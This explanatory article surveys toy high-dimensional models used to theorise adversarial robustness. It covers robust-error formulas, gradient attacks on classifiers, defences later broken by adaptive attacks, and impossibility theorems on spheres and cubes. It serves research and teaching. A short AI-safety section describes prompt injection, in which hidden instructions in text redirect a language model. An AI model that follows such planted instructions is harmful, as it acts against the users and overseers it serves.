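# Toy high-dimensional models in the theory of adversarial robustness

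## What is a toy high-dimensional model of adversarial robustness?

A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "school bus". Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep returning the right label when somebody slightly alters the input to make it fail. Neural networks trained in the usual way turned out to have very little adversarial robustness. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed the pixels of correctly classified photographs by amounts too small to notice, and the network then labelled a series of them as ostriches. They called such inputs adversarial examples, and there is now a large literature on attacks, defences and theory.

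Nobody can write down the probability distribution that photographs come from, so many theorists study adversarial robustness in a toy model. This is a classification problem in which they specify exactly where the data come from, what the adversary may do and which classifiers are considered, so that they can prove statements about it. "High-dimensional" means that each input has many coordinates, as an image has many pixels. The theorems usually describe what happens as the number of coordinates grows.

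### Budgets, norms and two kinds of error

An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, d is 10,000. For simplicity, there are only two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, without changing the correct label. This definition is precise only once "slightly" and "correct" are defined.

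"Slightly" means within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the adversary may make, measured in a stated norm. A norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The choice of norm matters a great deal in high dimension, though it hardly matters in low dimension. For example, a change of 0.01 to each of 10,000 coordinates has ℓ∞ size 0.01 but ℓ2 size 1.

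In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a practical reason for using ℓ∞. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A sensible classifier should not react to a change smaller than that, even if the change affects every pixel. Still, both norms only crudely measure whether two images look the same to a person.

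The theory counts a prediction as correct if it matches the example's original label, whatever the adversary does to the example within the budget. This is harmless for small ε but can become strange for larger ε, as in the worked example below.

Two error rates follow. The standard error of a classifier f is the share of fresh inputs that it gets wrong as they are:

P[ f(x) ≠ y ].

The robust error is the share of fresh inputs that it gets wrong after some change within the budget:

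P[ there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y ].

The adversary can always choose δ = 0, so the robust error includes all ordinary mistakes and is at least as large as the standard error. Standard accuracy is one minus the standard error, and robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

If the distribution is known, the Bayes classifier attains the lowest possible standard error by choosing the likelier label at each point x. No rule this simple works for robust error. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that the label a classifier gives at x also affects every example within distance ε of x, so the classifier cannot be optimised one point at a time. This causes much of the theory's difficulty, even in problems where minimising standard error is a textbook exercise.

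The last basic notion is a way of training. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters w of a classifier to make its average loss on the training examples small, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an example. Adversarial training does the same with the worst perturbation of each example within the budget in place of the example itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a problem in two layers:

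minimise over w the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(w, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current classifier, and the outer minimisation is training against that attack.

### What a toy model fixes

A complete toy model has four entries.

1. The data distribution, meaning a recipe that produces pairs (x, y).
2. The adversary, meaning a norm and a budget. The definition of robust error lets the adversary pick the best change for each input, so in effect this adversary knows the classifier completely.
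3. The class of classifiers. It might contain only linear rules, or neural networks with two layers, or every function whatsoever.
4. The learning method, which turns n training examples into a classifier. It might be as plain as taking an average. It might be gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The number of examples a method needs to reach a given error is its sample complexity.

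Theorists often leave the third or fourth entry open on purpose. An impossibility theorem that covers every classifier, or every learning method, rules out much more than one about linear rules, since no better design can get around it. Other questions need all four entries. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) specify data, attack, network and training separately because they ask whether training finds a robust classifier that is known to exist. When two results about robustness seem to contradict each other, comparing the four entries is a good first step, because the results often concern different problems.

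### The Gaussian model

The simplest model in wide use has one cloud of points per class. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define it as follows. Flip a fair coin to choose the label y. Then draw x from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud centred at θ if y = +1 and at −θ if y = −1, with the same spread σ in every direction. In one line,

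x = yθ + σz,

where z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. The vector θ carries all the information about the classes, and σ controls how much the clouds overlap. The learner sees examples but does not know θ.

A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Setting w = θ gives the Bayes classifier for this model. A natural way to learn w is to estimate θ by multiplying each training input by its label and averaging the results.

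The model is convenient because the robust error of any linear classifier has an exact formula, which can be derived in four short steps.

First, rewrite what it means to be right. The classifier is correct on (x, y) when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. Call this quantity the margin. After a change δ the margin becomes

y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ + y⟨w, δ⟩.

The adversary controls only the second term and wants it as negative as possible.

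Second, find the worst δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget the adversary may move every coordinate by up to ε, independently of the others. Moving coordinate i can lower the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|, and the choice δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ) achieves exactly that. Added over all coordinates, the loss of margin is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d|. Under an ℓ2 budget the adversary has a fixed total length to spend and does best by pushing straight against w, with δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂. The loss of margin is then ε‖w‖₂. (For any other norm the same argument works with what mathematicians call the dual norm of w, and Schmidt and colleagues write their proof in that generality.)

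Third, find the distribution of the margin before the attack. Substituting x = yθ + σz, and using y² = 1, gives

y⟨w, x⟩ = ⟨w, θ⟩ + σy⟨w, z⟩.

A weighted sum of independent mean-zero normal variables is also normal, and flipping its sign doesn't change its distribution. So the margin is normal with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, which reduces the d-dimensional problem to a one-dimensional one.

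Fourth, put the pieces together. The adversary wins when the original margin is no larger than the amount the attack can remove. For the ℓ∞ adversary that means a normal number with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂ falls below ε‖w‖₁. Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, and the result is

robust error = Φ( −(⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, with Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16, Φ(−2) ≈ 0.023 and Φ(−3) ≈ 0.0013. For the ℓ2 adversary, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁ in the numerator. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error. Dobriban and colleagues derive the same expression for weights of unit length and σ = 1.

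The fraction inside Φ is a signal-to-noise ratio, where ⟨w, θ⟩ is the signal and σ‖w‖₂ is the noise. An ℓ∞ adversary can reduce the signal by an amount proportional to ‖w‖₁. For a fixed ‖w‖₂, ‖w‖₁ is smallest when all the weight is on one coordinate and √d times larger when the weight is spread equally across all d coordinates. Spreading the weight averages out noise well, but it also lets the adversary reduce the signal the most.

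Researchers still regularly use the formula. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) uses a version with more general noise to analyse a simplified form of the transformer, the architecture behind language models. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) applies the Gaussian assumption to the features a pretrained network computes instead of to the raw inputs, and classifies those features with the Bayes classifier for Gaussian clouds.

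### Why deep networks have no such formula

The result depended on the second step, which worked because a linear rule responds to δ in the same way at every input and adds up the effects of δ's coordinates. The worst change can therefore be found by choosing each of the d coordinates separately, and each choice is trivial.

In a deep network, the effect of changing several pixels is no longer the sum of the effects of changing each one. A typical unit passes on its input if that input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on which units are active, and that depends on all the other pixels. As a function of δ, the loss has many peaks. Szegedy and colleagues described the smallest perturbation as hard to compute exactly and approximated it instead. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial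 Examples*, note that finding the nearest error is in general NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

Practitioners instead use gradients to search for a change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the network as linear around x and moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth loss, this step is exactly the worst ℓ∞ change derived above. Projected gradient descent, the method that Mądry and colleagues recommend, takes many smaller steps and brings the result back within ε of x after each one. In 2017 they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. They found many distinct local maxima with nearly the same loss, which suggested that one good run is about as damaging as another, but they conceded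 that isolated higher maxima could exist. An attack on a deep network therefore gives only a lower bound on its robust error, since the search may miss a harmful change that exists. For a linear classifier in the Gaussian model, the robust error can be computed exactly.

Adversarial training shows the same gap. For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has a closed-form solution. An ℓ∞ adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every margin, so training can use the reduced margins directly. Training a deep network requires a new, imperfect search for the worst perturbation at every step.

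### An example with 10,000 coordinates

An example with d = 10,000 coordinates shows the effect of dimension. It follows a calculation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Given the label, the coordinates are independent, and each has mean 0.03 times the label and variance 1. This is the Gaussian model with every entry of θ equal to 0.03 and σ = 1.

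A single coordinate is almost worthless. Guessing the label from its sign is right with probability Φ(0.03), about 51.2%.

The linear classifier with every weight equal to 1 adds up all the coordinates and predicts the sign of the total. For an example with label +1, the means add up to 10,000 × 0.03 = 300. The variances add up to 10,000, so the standard deviation of the total is √10,000 = 100. The mean total is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the standard accuracy is Φ(3), about 99.9%. The classifier is this accurate even though each coordinate is nearly useless alone, because the mean of the total grows in proportion to d and its standard deviation only in proportion to √d.

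An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every coordinate by 0.06 away from the correct label. Each coordinate has standard deviation 1, so a shift of 0.06 in any one of them is too small to notice against the noise. But the shifts all have the same sign, so they change the total by 10,000 × 0.06 = 600. For an example with label +1, the mean of the total drops from 300 to −300, while the standard deviation stays at 100. Accuracy falls to Φ(−3), about 0.1%. The formula gives the same result, since ⟨w, θ⟩ = 300, ‖w‖₁ = 10,000 and ‖w‖₂ = 100, so the robust error is Φ(−(300 − 600)/100) = Φ(3).

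Suppose instead that a coin flip decides, for each coordinate separately, whether it moves up or down by 0.06. This change is the same size as the adversary's in both norms (0.06 in ℓ∞ and 6 in ℓ2), but the shifts mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation 0.06 × 100 = 6, which is small compared with the total of 300. Adding the shifts to the existing noise raises the standard deviation from 100 to √(100² + 6²) ≈ 100.2, so the classifier makes two or three extra mistakes per 100,000 inputs and its accuracy is still about 99.9%.

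So the adversary moves the total by 600, while a random change moves it by about 6. The ratio of 100 is the square root of the dimension, and it comes entirely from the direction of the change. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same contrast in trained networks. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced it to 0%.

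The adversary can make smaller changes to each coordinate as d grows. Keeping standard accuracy at 99.9% requires each coordinate to have a mean of 3/√d, and shifting each coordinate by twice that amount is enough for the attack at any d. With 100 coordinates, the adversary must move each one by 0.6, which is hard to overlook, but with a million coordinates, 0.006 is enough.

The effect depends on limiting the adversary in the ℓ∞ norm. The centre of each cloud is at Euclidean distance 0.03 × 100 = 3 from the origin, and this distance is the same in every dimension because each coordinate of the centre has size 3/√d. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.06 would therefore lower accuracy only from 99.87% to 99.84%, whatever d is. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 allows only a small change in each coordinate, but together these changes can move a point a Euclidean distance of 0.06 × 100 = 6.

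The other is that 6 is also the distance between the two class centres, so an altered +1 example has exactly the distribution of an untouched −1 example. No classifier can tell the two apart, and it is debatable whether the "correct label" has stayed the same. A smaller budget avoids this objection. With ε = 0.015, the robust accuracy of the sum is Φ(1.5), about 93%. Tsipras and colleagues instead add a coordinate that agrees with the label most of the time and that the adversary's budget is too small to flip, so some information about the label always survives the attack.

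### The models to come

That modified example is one of five models that recur in the theory. Gilmer and colleagues put the data on two concentric spheres. Min and Vidal use many small clusters. They adapt this setting from *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), making the cluster centres exactly perpendicular instead of nearly uncorrelated.

| Model | How the data arise | Adversary's norm | Where defined |
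|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | One Gaussian cloud per class, centred at θ and −θ | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 | Schmidt and colleagues |
| Bernoulli | Every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class's pattern slightly more than half the time | ℓ∞ | Schmidt and colleagues |
| Strong-and-weak-feature | One coordinate equals the label with a probability such as 95%; many others each carry a trace of it | ℓ∞ | Tsipras and colleagues |
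| Concentric spheres | Points lie on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 1.3, and the label records which | ℓ2 | Gilmer and colleagues |
| Orthonormal clusters | K small Gaussian clouds at perpendicular unit vectors, sorted into two classes; the learner sees only the class | ℓ2 | Min and Vidal |

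## Why prove theorems about a made-up distribution?

Researchers who use these five distributions know that none of them looks much like a collection of photographs. They turned to such problems partly because experiments on real networks had often failed to show which defences work.

### Defences that passed their tests and failed later

A defence is a change to a network, its training or its inputs intended to make it robust. Researchers usually test a defence by attacking the defended network and reporting its remaining accuracy. An attack can miss harmful changes to an input, so a defence that only makes those changes harder to find can score as well as one that makes the network robust.

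Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out two others that came with proofs. Seven of the nine interfered with the gradients that attacks follow, for example by adding randomness. Adversarial examples still existed, but standard attacks could no longer find them. The researchers used attacks that worked around the interference, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Adversarial training did not have this flaw and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

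Researchers then began to test each defence against attacks designed specifically for it, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences that researchers had tried to test this way. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a more recent defence for image classifiers and also found very little robustness.

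Careless testing explains part of this record. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that many of the defences were broken by attacks that already existed when the defences came out. But better testing would not remove the asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe, in which an attacker needs one success while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Only a proof can show this, because it covers every change within the budget, including those that no known attack would find.

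A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the budget alters a real network's answer on a given input. According to Schwinn and colleagues, most certification methods either fail to scale to large datasets or require a lot of computation, and they leave a wide gap between what they guarantee and what attacks achieve. A certificate also covers only one network, so it doesn't show whether a better network was possible or why this one is weak. To answer those questions, a theorist needs to know the data distribution.

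### Finding out what to blame

When a network classifies 47% of photographs correctly under attack, nobody knows the highest accuracy possible. Perhaps no classifier can do much better on such images. Perhaps a better one exists, but finding it would take more examples or an impractical amount of computation. Or perhaps the training method produced a bad classifier when the same data and computation could have produced a good one.

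The best achievable robustness is often known in a toy model, so researchers can compare their results against it. *SynBench* (2022), a benchmark built on synthetic data, uses the exact formula for the best classifier of Gaussian classes under an ℓ2 budget. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) compares its guarantee with the known optimum for the concentric spheres.

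The spheres also show how to narrow down the cause of a failure. One class lies at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.3. A rule that labels a point "outer" if its distance from the origin exceeds 1.15 is always correct, and no ℓ2 change smaller than 0.15 can make it err, because a change can't alter that distance by more than its own length. So a robust classifier exists for this data. The labels also have no noise, as *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) points out, so a network can't fail by fitting noise.

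Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million test points, but they still found adversarial examples. Starting from a typical point on the inner sphere, they found an error only 0.18 away along the sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

To see whether the architecture was at fault, they tried a simpler network, which predicts "outer" when

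α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input and training sets the coefficients αᵢ. This network is perfect exactly when every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1, so they could check for errors by reading the coefficients, without running an attack. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, training reached a perfect solution. With a fixed set of one million, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of its coefficients were out of range. They then started the network at a perfect solution and continued training. Adversarial examples reappeared within about 1,000 steps, because training lowers the average loss and the average can improve while the worst case deteriorates.

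A million examples are still plenty for a different method. In high dimension, two random points on a sphere of radius r are close to r√2 apart. The distance is about 1.41 between two inner points, 1.84 between two outer points, and 1.64 between one of each. Linking every pair closer than 1.5 joins the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points unlinked, and a small change to a new point barely affects its links. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses this idea to build a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest sample. Schmidt and colleagues had already guessed that the problem was the model class rather than a shortage of information, since the spheres problem has only one degree of freedom. The linking rule is tailored to spheres and would not be used on photographs, but it shows that the examples contained enough information and that the networks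 failed to use it.

A toy model also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Gilmer and colleagues varied only the dimension, keeping the radii, the first network and its training fixed. Below 100 dimensions their attack found no errors, though some may have existed. The average distance to an error was about 0.7 at 100 dimensions and 0.18 at 500. This experiment isn't possible with photographs, because adding pixels also changes how much detail they contain. Schmidt and colleagues tuned their Gaussian and Bernoulli models so that a single example is enough for low standard (non-robust) error in both. Any difference in how hard it is to learn robustly must then come from the shape of the data.

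### What each kind of theorem shows

A lower bound is a proof that every learner needs at least a certain number of examples or amount of computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed in the Gaussian model. They call the model's simplicity "a strength" because any richer problem that can "simulate" the Gaussian model is at least as hard.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose a learner solves the richer problem robustly from few examples. We can convert examples from the Gaussian model into examples of the richer problem by a fixed recipe, such as appending coordinates of pure noise, and train the learner on them. To classify a new Gaussian point, we convert it the same way and apply the trained classifier. As long as a small change to the original point produces an equally small change in the converted one, this procedure learns the Gaussian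 model robustly from few examples, which the theorem rules out. So such a learner can't exist.

The argument depends on the conversion, so a problem does not inherit the bound just by being more complicated. Suppose the richer problem includes a coordinate that equals the label and that the adversary can't flip. Converting a new point would then require already knowing its label, and the argument would fail. Schmidt and colleagues don't claim a conversion for real images, and they list reasons the bound might not apply to them. The noise in images may be smaller relative to the signal. The bound also applies to learners that must work for most possible values of θ, and a learner with good prior knowledge might succeed on the one that matters. Convolutional layers, which process every part of an image in the same way, already build in some prior knowledge.

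An impossibility result proves that, on some distribution, no classifier is robust, or every classifier with a given error rate is fragile. One such distribution is enough to refute the claim that a clever defence can always make an accurate classifier robust. Toy models can refute explanations in the same way. Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on the sphere where their toy data lie, which contradicts several researchers' earlier proposal that such examples lie off the surface on which real data lie.

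An impossibility result for one distribution does not show that natural data share the problem. A 2018 paper by Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi proved limits that apply to any classifier, including people. Schmidt and colleagues objected that people easily recognise the altered images that fool networks, which is evidence that natural data don't share the problem. Gilmer and colleagues checked their own theorem about spheres against the handwritten digits in MNIST. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A classifier could in principle make all its errors there. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its error rate did not make its fragility unavoidable.

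A positive result is a proof that, under stated conditions, a robust classifier exists or some method finds one. Its practical value depends on whether real data meet those conditions.

No theorem can guarantee robustness for every distribution, because some distributions have no robust classifier. The Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates is one of them when the ℓ∞ budget is 0.03. That budget is just large enough for the adversary to shift both class means to the origin, and every classifier is then wrong half the time.

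Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that a classifier can have low robust error under an ℓ2 budget only if at least one class puts nearly all its probability into a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. They call such a class concentrated. For example, if a classifier assigns one class to a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, a point in the ball is safe from perturbations of size ε only if it lies more than ε from the edge. The safe points therefore form a ball of radius 1 − ε, which takes up a fraction (1 − ε)^d of the volume, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. A classical inequality from geometry extends the argument to regions of any shape.

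Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same tiny set. The positive theorem of Pal and colleagues uses the stronger condition that each class has its own region and that examples of one class rarely fall within 2ε of another's region. A classifier that predicts each class everywhere within ε of its region is then robust. The theorem gives no general method for finding the regions from examples. People classify images fairly robustly, and Pal and colleagues infer from this that image classes are probably concentrated. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't establish how far apart the regions are, and hence how large a perturbation any classifier could withstand.

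### From 2015 to the burst of 2018

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard described their work as the first theory of the adversarial examples found in deep networks. They proved limits on the robustness of linear and quadratic classifiers that hold regardless of how the classifiers are trained. For linear classifiers, the limit depends on the distance between the average inputs of the two classes.

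Fawzi and colleagues' running example is a square image of d pixels with a single line across it, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and slightly darker in the second. A linear classifier can't detect the line's direction, but it can classify every image correctly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels. An ℓ2 change of size a√d is enough to reverse its answer, and no other linear classifier with zero error is more robust on average. With four pixels and a = 0.05, that is a barely visible change of 0.1. A quadratic classifier can respond to the line's direction, and fooling it takes a change that visibly alters that direction. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples arise when classifiers aren't flexible enough for their task.

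Several results from 2018 cast doubt on that diagnosis because they covered every classifier or every learning method, however flexible. The spheres paper appeared in January, the paper by the three Fawzis in February and the Gaussian lower bound in April. Pal and colleagues write that the broken defences motivated such impossibility results. Positive theory also appeared that year, including *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) and the spectral method for the spheres.

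### Why AI safety researchers care

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems act as people intend. Its research agenda *Learning Theory* includes worst-case robustness as a problem area. It argues that a safety argument based on average behaviour offers little assurance if an attacker can force a system into rare but unsafe states. The networks trained on spheres are a small example, because 20 million random tests without an error did not rule out errors close to typical points.

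The same gap appears in proposals for training advanced AI. AISI mentions a scheme based on debate between AI systems, for which researchers can show that a property such as honesty holds in all but a small fraction of cases. In medicine or law, a single error could cause serious harm, and an attacker would look for one. AISI therefore asks for theorems that bound the worst harm an adversary of given power can cause. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, and AISI also asks whether theorists can model this as a perturbation of the model's features.

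Researchers disagree about how much to simplify. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that even robustness to small perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade. They argue that if the field can't make progress on well-defined problems, it has little hope with the vaguer ones that language models pose. They also present the opposing view, that the field has finally moved on from academic exercises to real attackers, who aren't limited to small perturbations. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) credits simplified problems with driving progress but warns against concentrating on any one of them, since someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image, a change that small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budgets don't allow.

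## Does high dimension by itself make adversarial examples unavoidable?

High dimension does not by itself make adversarial examples unavoidable. If each class keeps to a small enough part of the space, and the classes stay apart, a robust classifier exists in any dimension. Dimension matters more when the data spread out over the space. In high dimension, almost every point of a sphere lies close to any region that isn't extremely small, so even rare errors are close to almost all inputs. The attack on the sphere-trained networks also suggests that dimension plays a role, since it found errors only once the inputs had 100 coordinates or more.

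### Why rare errors are close to almost every point

Gilmer and colleagues study two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, the inner one with radius 1. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the distance from a typical point on it to the nearest error depends on how the errors are arranged. Many small patches scattered over the sphere would be close to every point, while a single compact patch would be far from most points.

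The isoperimetric inequality shows which arrangement of errors is best for the defender. Its familiar form is that a ball has the smallest surface of all shapes with a given volume. The version for spheres uses caps. A cap is the part of a sphere beyond a flat cut, like the polar region of a globe. Among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap grows least when we add every point within a fixed distance of it. Errors that cover a given share of the sphere are therefore farthest from the average point when they form a cap.

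On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at height 0.98, almost at the pole. In 500 dimensions, it begins at a height of only about 0.10. A random point's height above the equator is one of its 500 coordinates, whose squares add up to 1. This height is close to normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.045 here. Nearly the whole sphere therefore lies in a narrow band around the equator, whichever direction we call north. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the cap begins at height 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10. A point at the average height, zero, is only about 0.10 from the cap.

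The same reasoning for any error rate gives the bound

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With one error in ten million, the bound is 5.20/√500 ≈ 0.23. Robustness is therefore expensive. To double the distance from 0.10, a classifier must cut its error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000. At a fixed error rate of 1%, the bound shrinks to 0.01 when n reaches 50,000.

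The bound covers every classifier that makes errors, however it was trained. It doesn't apply to the rule that labels points beyond radius 1.15 "outer", because that rule makes no errors. On the spheres, high dimension puts typical points close to errors when a classifier makes them, but it doesn't make errors unavoidable.

### How trained networks compare with the bound

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three architectures, using training sets that ranged from 1,000 examples to an unlimited supply. Their attack moved a point in the direction that raised the loss and returned it to the sphere after every step, so the true label of each error it found was certain. For networks that made enough errors to count in a million random samples, the average distance to an error was close to the largest the bound allows. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed nearly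 the same curve of distance against error rate as the much simpler quadratic network.

The geometric account fits less well for the network that made no errors on 20 million test points but had a mean distance of 0.18 to an error. A cap at that distance would cover about one part in 35,000 of the inner sphere, so almost 300 of the 10 million test points there would have fallen in it. The network's errors must therefore cover less of the sphere than the cap would and be more scattered. Geometry explains how such an accurate network can have errors this close, but it would also have allowed an equally accurate network to be more robust.

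The distance of 0.18 should also be compared with the gap between the spheres. A point on the inner sphere is only 0.3 from the nearest point on the outer sphere, so a change of 0.15 is enough to fool any classifier on one of the two. The errors at 0.18 are remarkable because they lie on the inner sphere itself, where a perfect classifier makes none.

The quadratic network shows where such errors can hide. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and each of its 500 coefficients αᵢ sets the distance, 1/√αᵢ, at which the boundary crosses one axis. Training on unlimited data got every coefficient right. With a million examples, 325 were out of range according to the paper's main text, whose figures are used here, and the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.)

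An ellipsoid can be wrong along 325 axes and still almost never err, because the network's sum for a typical point averages the coefficients over all the axes. On the inner sphere each squared coordinate is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient. If that average is 0.80, the sum is about 0.80 for inner points and 1.69 × 0.80 ≈ 1.35 for outer ones, safely on either side of the threshold of 1. Coefficients that are too large cancel those that are too small. The network errs only on points with unusual weight on the wrong axes, and random sampling practically never produces one. By the same kind of estimate, a rule for 2,000 coordinates can even ignore 62% of them and err only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs.

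### A theorem for every classifier, even a perfect one

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a more general result that also covers classifiers with no errors. It applies to classes on a sphere, or to images in the cube where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the classifier assigns a class at most half of the space, which is true of at least one class whenever there are two or more. It also assumes that the class is spread out, meaning that its probability density never exceeds V times that of the uniform distribution.

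The proof for the sphere is short. The points that the classifier does not assign to the class cover at least half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within distance ε of them cover at least as much as the points within ε of a half-sphere. What remains is the safe region, and it covers at most 0.63·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere. The class can put at most V times that much probability there, so the share of its points that are both correctly classified and safe is at most

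0.63 · V · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

For a class spread evenly over half of a sphere in 500 dimensions, V is 2. At most 10% of its points are safe from changes of size 0.1, and at most 6 in 100,000 from changes of size 0.2. But nearly all points lie within 0.1 of the equator, so if the second class fills the other half, a small change moves them into the region that really belongs to the other class. Under the theorem's definition, a changed point keeps its original label and so counts as an adversarial example, though it would be more natural to say that its label has changed.

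In the cube, the share of a class that is safe under an ℓ2 budget of ε is at most U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the peak density. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension. With U = 2, at most 1.4% of a class is safe from changes of length 1, which in a million-pixel image can be as small as 0.001 per pixel. The theorem is necessarily much weaker for ℓ∞ budgets. Suppose the class consists of all images whose first pixel is darker than one half. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, a classifier that checks only that pixel can be fooled on just a fifth of the class, however many other pixels there are.

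The answer depends on how spread out the classes are. In the 500-dimensional example with ε = 0.2, the theorem guarantees nothing once the density V exceeds about 35,000. Fixing the signs of just 16 of the 500 coordinates is enough to pass that threshold, because it confines a class to 1/65,536 of the sphere. Images are far more constrained than this, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

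Shafahi and colleagues use enlarged MNIST digits to illustrate that dimension can rise without affecting the best achievable robustness. They replace each original pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Copying a change of length ε into the larger image gives a change of length bε, and averaging over each block turns any change of length bε in the larger image into one of length at most ε in the original. A classifier for either size can therefore be converted into one for the other that is equally robust relative to the size of the image.

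When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits, ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool. Adversarially trained networks did not, and they withstood perturbations with about twice the norm each time the image width doubled. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attributed the ordinary networks' growing vulnerability to training rather than dimension. They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 coordinates. Although the dimensions are almost the same, networks trained on the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference to classes of complex images being more spread out. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the adversary's strength and the norm.

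### Classes that fill little of the space

A robust classifier requires at least one class to be concentrated in the sense of Pal and colleagues, with nearly all its probability in an exponentially small volume. This is different from "concentration of measure", the fact that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any set covering half of it. Concentration of measure helps the adversary when the classes are spread out, but a class packed into a small enough volume can avoid this effect.

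Pal and colleagues give an example on the sphere in which all points of class 1 lie within distance 0.1 of a fixed point P, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 grows without limit towards P, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for that class.

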